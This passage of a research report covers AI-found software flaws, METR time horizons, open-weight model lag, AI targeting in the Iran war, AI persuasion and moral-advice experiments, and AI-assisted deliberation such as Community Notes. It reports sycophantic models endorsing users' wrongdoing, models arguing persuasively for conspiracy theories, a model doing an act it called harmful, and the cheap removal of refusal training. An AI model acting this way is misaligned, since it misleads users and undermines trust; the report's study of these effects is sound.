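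Those flaws mostly existed before anyone recorded them, so the surge reflects what people know about software more than how bad it is. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the number of recorded flaws also doubles the number exploited, from 670 to roughly 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found a rise of almost 100% in exploitation. However, exploitation was already increasing before this year's surge. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

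VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), one of the company's researchers said that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. But the count includes only flaws that somebody chose to report. A criminal or spy agency that finds one with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the count may miss the most dangerous cases.

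Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. By the middle of the year Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to published records. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cites a later count by VulnCheck, in which Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. After maintainers write a fix, users still have to install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

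In the long run, defenders might gain the advantage, because AI can both find and repair software flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has repaired it. The dangerous period is the transition, when AI has made flaws easy to find but hospitals and water companies still run old software.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving is METR's time horizon. METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has AI models try the same tasks and fits a curve:

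chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would, and it cannot necessarily work alone for two hours.

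The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with three- or fourfold under the earlier trend of doubling every six or seven months.

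The doubling time is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human task times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

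Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where it is easy to train a model on problems with checkable answers.

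These figures do not measure destructive capability. The time horizon is more than 20 times as long as in March 2025, but there is no sign that destructive capability has grown by as much. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Growing a pathogen, like making coffee and unlike writing code, requires manual work.

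A 50% success rate is also more useful in some fields than in others. Someone attacking a computer can often try again after losing almost nothing, while a failed laboratory step may waste weeks. But on software tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help only with the last group.

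### How soon open models catch up

How fast destructive capability spreads depends on how soon the abilities of the best AI models reach everyone. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models had been an average of about three months behind the best models of any kind. As of late 2026, the leading open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

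If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader has a bit more than half its horizon, and one six months behind has about a third. For safety, the delay matters more than the ratio. A company that discovers its model can help with a weapon can block those requests and ban users who keep making them. With an open-weight model, users can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse, and nobody can recall the copies. So anyone may be able to download a similar model only a few months after a commercial model first shows signs of a danger. By comparison, California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to taking effect, which is fairly quick for a law.

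The delay may be longer for the abilities that matter most. AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. The largest open models run on hardware that few individuals own, though criminal groups and small states can afford to rent it.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

Armed forces can use AI to do more damage with the weapons they already have. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven, which uses AI to help find and select targets, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Only a few militaries have this capability so far, but it lets them use more force before anyone has time to reconsider.

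One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

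Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't know whether AI contributed to the deaths. Old intelligence could have misled human planners too, and a good AI system might have noticed that the building was a school. But at the same error rate, a force that strikes faster makes more mistakes a day and has less time to catch each one. If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes about one such mistake daily, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes about ten.

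### Why harm has not kept pace

Sceptics can point out that destructive knowledge has been spreading for decades without a matching rise in mass murder. Hanson's complaint that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage is still largely fair. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, tried several times to kill people with germs and failed. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult wanted.

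Aum had the intent and the money but lacked the skill. Whoever sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 probably had the skill but did not want to kill on a large scale. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax, though a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. People with both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale have been extremely rare.

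This explains why harm has stayed low, but it is a poor reason to expect that to continue. To use invented numbers, suppose 8,000 people in the world want to start a deadly epidemic, and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If skill and intent are unrelated, we should expect fewer than one person to have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, about 80 people would have both, though a shortage of materials would stop some of them.

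Defence improves too, but faster in some fields than in others. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Vaccines take longer, even when they are developed at record speed. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and by then about 1.5 million people had died. Moderna had designed its own vaccine within days of the sequence's publication. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing, which better knowledge alone would not have shortened much.

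## Whether AI advisers improve moral judgement and conduct

AI may soon give many more people the skill to cause a catastrophe, so it would help if AI also made fewer people willing to cause one. An AI adviser can do this only if its advice is good, people consult it and listen, their judgement improves, their conduct follows and the change lasts. The success rates of these steps multiply. As an invented example, if half of all people consult an adviser, it gives good advice 90% of the time, good advice changes one judgement in five, half of those changes affect what people do, and a fifth of the effects last, then about 0.9% of people would end up behaving better. Experiments now give a rough idea of how well AI does at most of these steps.

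### How good the advice is

There is no agreed way to check whether moral advice is correct, so researchers often ask ordinary people to rate it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without being told which came from people and which from OpenAI's GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared the later model GPT-4o with "The Ethicist", the New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But such ratings measure readers' immediate impressions, and a fluent answer that agrees with the reader may be rated highly whether or not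 it is right.

A stricter test, MoReBench, uses marking schemes that philosophers wrote for moral dilemmas, listing the points a good answer should cover. Strong models' answers earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this was unfair, and asked models to write marking schemes too. On 100 cases, schemes by three leading models included between 83.6% and 89% of the philosophers' points, according to an AI judge. They also used AI models to rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' points that seemed too specific, which raised the average score for models' answers from 71% to 89%.

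Much smaller models did nearly as well at writing the schemes. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' points. Either models pick up moral knowledge very easily, or a long list of considerations is a poor test of judgement. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. A president deciding whether to order a missile strike probably already knows most of the considerations and needs help weighing them.

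Agreement with philosophers is also a debatable standard, because philosophers disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could imitate one of them.

Advice can also be inconsistent. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of its answers to each of 767 Americans and asked them to judge a similar dilemma. People tended to follow the answer they had read, even if they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. If users cannot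 tell that advice has influenced them, they are unlikely to notice when it is bad. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Zhu and Lazar cite recent work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Advice that flatters

AI models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The data included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

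Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not. The flattered participants rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. One reason may be that the flattering AI mentioned the other person less often. In a separate experiment with imaginary conflicts, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28%.

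These figures compare two kinds of AI, so they do not show whether plain-spoken advice is better than none. They also measure what people said they would do, not whether people actually apologised. The results are worrying mainly because people liked the flattering AI more. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training models on users' approval will therefore tend to make the models worse advisers. The same preference may have inflated GPT-4o's ratings, which were higher than Appiah's.

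### What a conversation can change

The best-known evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes arguing against that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something neutral. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another.

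Those exact figures are now in some doubt. In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to Phelan, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers. The data still show a fall in belief of about 20%, which was present two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

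The method also works on more political beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and the firmest believers changed their minds the most. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that people who had viewed Jews unfavourably viewed them more favourably after discussing such a theory with an AI. Of these results, this is the closest to moral change. Buchanan and Powell argue that a false belief in danger is enough to make people hostile to outsiders, so correcting the belief might remove some of the hostility.

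Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI political persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue about 707 British political issues with 76,977 people. The most effective strategy was to give a lot of facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which tries to connect an argument with the listener's values, was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

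Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on American voters before the 2024 presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one.

AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in text-based dialogue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After further coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply.

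The effects vary greatly in how long they last:

| Experiment | What changed | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 12 to 17 points | No sign of fading after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion on a political issue | About 10 points | 36% to 42% after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, as told in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | Support for a candidate | 2 to 4 points | About a third after a month |
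| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinion on a political issue | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinions because someone who has learned that a claim is false has little reason to believe it again, while friends and news keep pushing political opinions back to where they were. This would fit Kiley and Vaisey's finding that people who change their answers to survey questions mostly return to their earlier answers. Moral outlooks are probably more like political opinions than like beliefs about a single event.

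An effect that small would offset little of the growth in destructive capability. If the number of people able to attempt a catastrophe doubles every two years, and AI conversations permanently dissuaded 2% of those who would otherwise attempt one, growth would cancel the benefit in about three weeks. But these experiments tested short conversations, and years of daily use might have a larger effect.

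### The same method spreads falsehoods

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when instructed to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when instructed to argue against it. The ordinary version argued for the theory just as readily and was about as persuasive. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments more highly than people who heard the case against it, and came away trusting AI more.

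After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, people believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief it caused by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, but hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

These protections depend on whoever runs the model, because listeners are poor at detecting falsehoods. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up. Even a well-meaning operator may not fully prevent falsehoods. In a commentary on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be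 truthful. A malicious operator can run an open-weight model without those instructions.

An accuracy rule is also less useful for moral questions than for factual ones. An AI could argue for a surprise attack using only true statements about the enemy's weapons.

### From opinion to action

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured changes in both opinions and actions. They had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

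The approaches that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

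In the same study, opinions moved most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose most among those who did. So AI can get people to act on values they already hold. This could be very useful to a campaign like the one against the slave trade, which had to turn public sympathy into pressure on Parliament. It could be equally useful to a violent movement with many passive sympathisers.

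In the contest with human experts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a group of professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21p, and the fundraisers raised it by 7p. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and these donors risked at most a pound, so the same techniques may not persuade a general to refuse an order or a government to give up a weapon that its rival keeps.

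AI models, like people, do not always act on their moral judgements. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a model could call an act harmful and still do it. A user who gets sensible moral advice from an AI therefore cannot assume that it would behave sensibly when carrying out a task.

However, training a model to give better advice may also improve its own conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it, but not on separate audits. This suggests that practice in giving moral advice can improve a model's behaviour in quite different situations. People may not benefit in the same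 way, since many don't follow the good advice they give others.

### Practice and lost skill

Even good advice could leave people worse at judging for themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Factory machines had made many craftsmen's skills worthless, and she argued that new technology might do the same to moral skills, which people also acquire by practice. Someone learns to settle quarrels fairly by settling many of them, some badly. Automated weapons, to take one of her examples, could leave soldiers with fewer moral decisions to make. She also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed it to.

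In a later essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that AI lacks self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. If she is right on both points, people who rely on AI for moral decisions are trusting something unfit to make them and losing the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

Lara and Deckers' Socratic adviser, which asks users for their reasons and challenges them, partly answers this worry. Its users would have to do much of the thinking, so they would get practice. If it asked good questions, they might even get more practice than they do now, since people make many moral decisions without reflecting.

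The persuasion experiments suggest that a Socratic adviser would have less immediate influence. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation and wrote nearly 300 words at a time, so participants spent much of the conversation reading. In the 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, and found it less persuasive than having no particular strategy. So a company or campaign that wants quick results has little reason to choose the Socratic design.

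Some evidence suggests that people can learn from an argument with an AI and apply the lesson later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. After a second attempt two months later, those who had discussed the first with an AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second. The AI seems to have encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as correcting facts.

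That is the opposite of deskilling, though the skill was judging facts, not right and wrong. None of these experiments tested Vallor's worry directly. A direct test would ask people who had relied on AI for moral advice for a year, and people who had not, to judge new cases without it, and then compare the two groups.

### Who would ask

In a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly half of people under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Knowing that AI wrote a message does not seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy shifted opinions by almost ten points, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference.

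*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that users may be reluctant to trust a machine with moral decisions if they believe it cannot fully think or feel. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

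As with moral bioenhancement, the people most likely to do harm are probably the least likely to volunteer. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues had larger effects on people who trusted AI and institutions, and most people planning mass murder probably trust neither. They might still ask an ordinary chatbot for practical help, and it could then argue with them as well as refuse. If that annoyed them, they could switch to an open-weight model that would help without arguing.

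None of these experiments measured violence or studied people in charge of armies, governments or AI companies. The participants were mostly online volunteers with little at stake. Leaders have more reason than most people to want good advice, because they can lose their power or their lives if they make mistakes. But powerful people have long attracted flatterers, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that leaders would find a flattering AI more trustworthy than an honest one.

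Researchers could test these effects more directly. Programmes that work with men at high risk of shooting someone could offer an AI adviser to a random half of the men and compare the two groups' arrests over the next few years. Researchers could also give several teams of experienced officials the same simulated nuclear crisis, provide only some teams with an AI adviser, and ask independent experts to judge the decisions without knowing which teams had used it. Even a very good result in the simulation would leave some doubt about what a president would do with the same advice in a real crisis.

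## Whether AI-assisted deliberation produces agreement that lasts

Advisers talk to people one at a time, but laws and treaties require many people to agree. In AI-assisted deliberation, a group discusses an issue while AI summarises the members' views, drafts statements they might all accept or acts as a mediator. Experiments show that this can bring a group's views closer together within an hour. There is much less evidence about whether the effect lasts for months, or about groups whose members could gain by breaking an agreement.

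### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Most groups had five members, who never spoke to one another. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

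1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Repeating the process gives the group several statements to choose from.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
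6. Each person writes a criticism of it, the machine produces revised statements, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. If three of the five people prefer A to B, A beats B. A statement that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule decides by the strength of the majorities. Under this rule, two nearly identical statements can't split the vote and let a less popular one win.

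The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group wrote statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional diplomats. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

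The groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, roughly as much as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions showed no such change. But groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so how good the mediator is may matter more than whether it is a machine.

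The statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

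Participants rated their positions only immediately before and after each session, so nobody knows whether the groups still agreed a week later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one-to-one AI persuasion disappeared within months, and agreement reached in a group could fade the same way. It might last longer because the participants worked out and wrote down their own reasons. Surveying the same people again after three months would test this at little expense.

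### Later experiments

Newer systems try to prepare people better for deliberation or spare them some of the work of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people thought through an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme members of these groups by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in groups that had no such preparation. However, 13.8% of the people who used the AI had switched sides before the discussion began, compared with 6.4% of those who had no preparation. The researchers could not tell whether the AI had helped these people think or had steered them.

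*Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. It argues that AI makes mediation faster, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would remove that burden, but the agreement probably wouldn't last as long. Someone who never heard the other side's reasons has no new reason to accept a compromise, or to defend it when friends object.

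### How bridging algorithms work

A bridging algorithm looks for items that people who usually disagree both rate well. The largest example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The system began under the name Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out its equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous a particular rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. X publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other checks.

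The algorithm infers which side a rater is on from past ratings alone, by searching for the numbers that best reproduce them. It also penalises large numbers, and the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint terms. As a result, it attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint before attributing any to the note's helpfulness.

Suppose a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for everyone, and f_u is +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. Everyone in the first camp rates a partisan note helpful, and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful. Another note gets an average of 0.8 from both camps. Ignoring the penalties, these numbers fit exactly:

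| Note | i_n | f_n | First camp's rating | Second camp's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Bridging | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8 |

The partisan note fails even if 90% of the raters come from the first camp and 90% of its ratings are therefore favourable. The bridging note should pass, but the penalty holds it back until enough people have rated it. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that with k ratings the score is multiplied by about k/(k + 9). The bridging note would score only 0.32 with ten ratings and would need 18 to reach 0.40.

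This caution makes the system slow and limits its coverage. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta's version published 6%. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that published notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Coverage looks easier to fix than speed. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte's alternative rule would have published about 36,000 more notes over roughly ten months, but it would typically have published the notes that X also published only 0.9 hours sooner.

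Community Notes also provides the best large record of whether such agreement lasts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between 2022 and 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was public, it received a surge of ratings, which became more favourable among people who shared the writer's viewpoint and more hostile among people with the opposite viewpoint. Notes on health and politics were among the most likely to disappear.

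This shows that agreement within a small group may not last once more people see it, a problem also familiar to negotiators who take a compromise back to the people they represent. It doesn't show that the early raters changed their minds, because most of the later ratings probably came from new people. Still, about 70% of the notes survived, on a platform where people quarrel a lot.

The algorithm can also look for agreement across the wrong divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X reduces viewpoints to a single dimension to avoid reading too much into the data. A note could therefore win support from both left and right while sharply dividing people by religion or nationality.

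### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP) used bridging and language models to look for common ground among people who work for peace. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes three separate dialogues followed by a joint one. The separate dialogues included at least 70 Israeli Jews, 28 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 13 Palestinian citizens of Israel, and the joint one included about 138 people.

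Participants answered questions anonymously in their own language and voted on some of each other's answers, and software predicted the missing votes. The organisers then selected answers using the Community Notes equation and a second method, which scored each answer by its lowest approval in any group. An answer with 95%, 90% and 60% approval in three groups would score 60%. The second method stopped the largest group from outvoting the others. GPT-4 condensed the selected answers into short statements, people from every side checked them, and all the participants voted again without any AI.

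The joint dialogue produced ten public statements, each with at least 84% support in every group. Participants ranked a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages as the most important of the five statements addressed to world leaders. The AI condensed the answers in a few hours, a job that can take months of discussion.

People still did some of the most useful work. Israeli Jewish participants had said that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023, and the facilitators worried that this would prevent discussion of its causes. Israelis and Palestinians reviewing the results together agreed to distinguish justifying the attack from explaining it, and participants could then discuss why it happened.

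The study had no control group, so nobody can say how much the AI added. Konya and colleagues point out that citizens' assemblies on less painful subjects usually produce recommendations with 60% to 95% support. But the study's participants were invited peacebuilders, who probably already agreed on a good deal.

ALLMEP has continued the work. In 2025 it surveyed more than 500 civil society leaders, and the results informed proposals for a UN conference, according to ALLMEP's *Amidst regional escalation, civil society took center stage in Paris*. In June 2026 ALLMEP announced the launch of an international fund similar to one the 2024 participants had demanded. ALLMEP had campaigned for such a fund for years before the dialogues, so the dialogues may have made little difference. That same month, Arab News' *Israeli, Palestinian civil society meet in France as two-state solution dims* (2026)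 reported that civil society groups were still calling for a permanent ceasefire.

### Bowling Green and Taiwan

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, expects rapid growth and wanted a 25-year plan. In early 2025 it asked people what they would like to see and let them post ideas and vote on others' through Polis, an open-source online platform that groups people by how they vote. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents cast more than a million votes, according to Government Technology. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, sorted their 3,940 ideas into a public report.

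PBS puts participation at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, but the site was open to the whole county, so the true share was lower. Turnout was still far higher than usual. Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told PBS that an ordinary meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

Residents agreed on a lot. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* reports that more than 80% of feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Volunteers then met monthly in eight groups to develop recommendations, which went into Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Getting them into the plan is a real result, but building anything still requires money and votes.

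Taiwan has used Polis for longer and, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, with particular success. In 2015 its government consulted the public about Uber, and participants who disagreed about the company still agreed on points such as insurance for passengers. Those points influenced the rules the government issued the next year. At that time, Polis grouped voters statistically and did not use a language model to write the conclusions.

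High participation and broad agreement don't guarantee a decision:

| Case | Participation | Agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine assembly | 200 people matched to the population | Less division immediately afterwards | None, since it was an experiment |
| Peacebuilders, 2024 | About 138 invited people | Ten statements with at least 84% support in every group | Demands sent to governments, with no clear effect |
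| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 volunteers | Over 80% positive on the riverfront, for example | A strategic plan in April 2026 |

### Doubts about the agreement

Vague wording makes a statement easier to endorse, but it cannot explain all the agreement in the 2024 dialogues. ALLMEP's *Research, Surveys & Polls* reports that over 92% of each group named "peace and human life" as the key value, which is too vague to help settle where a border should go. But at least 92% of each group also backed a demand to end "occupation and settlement expansion", which few Israeli politicians could safely call for.

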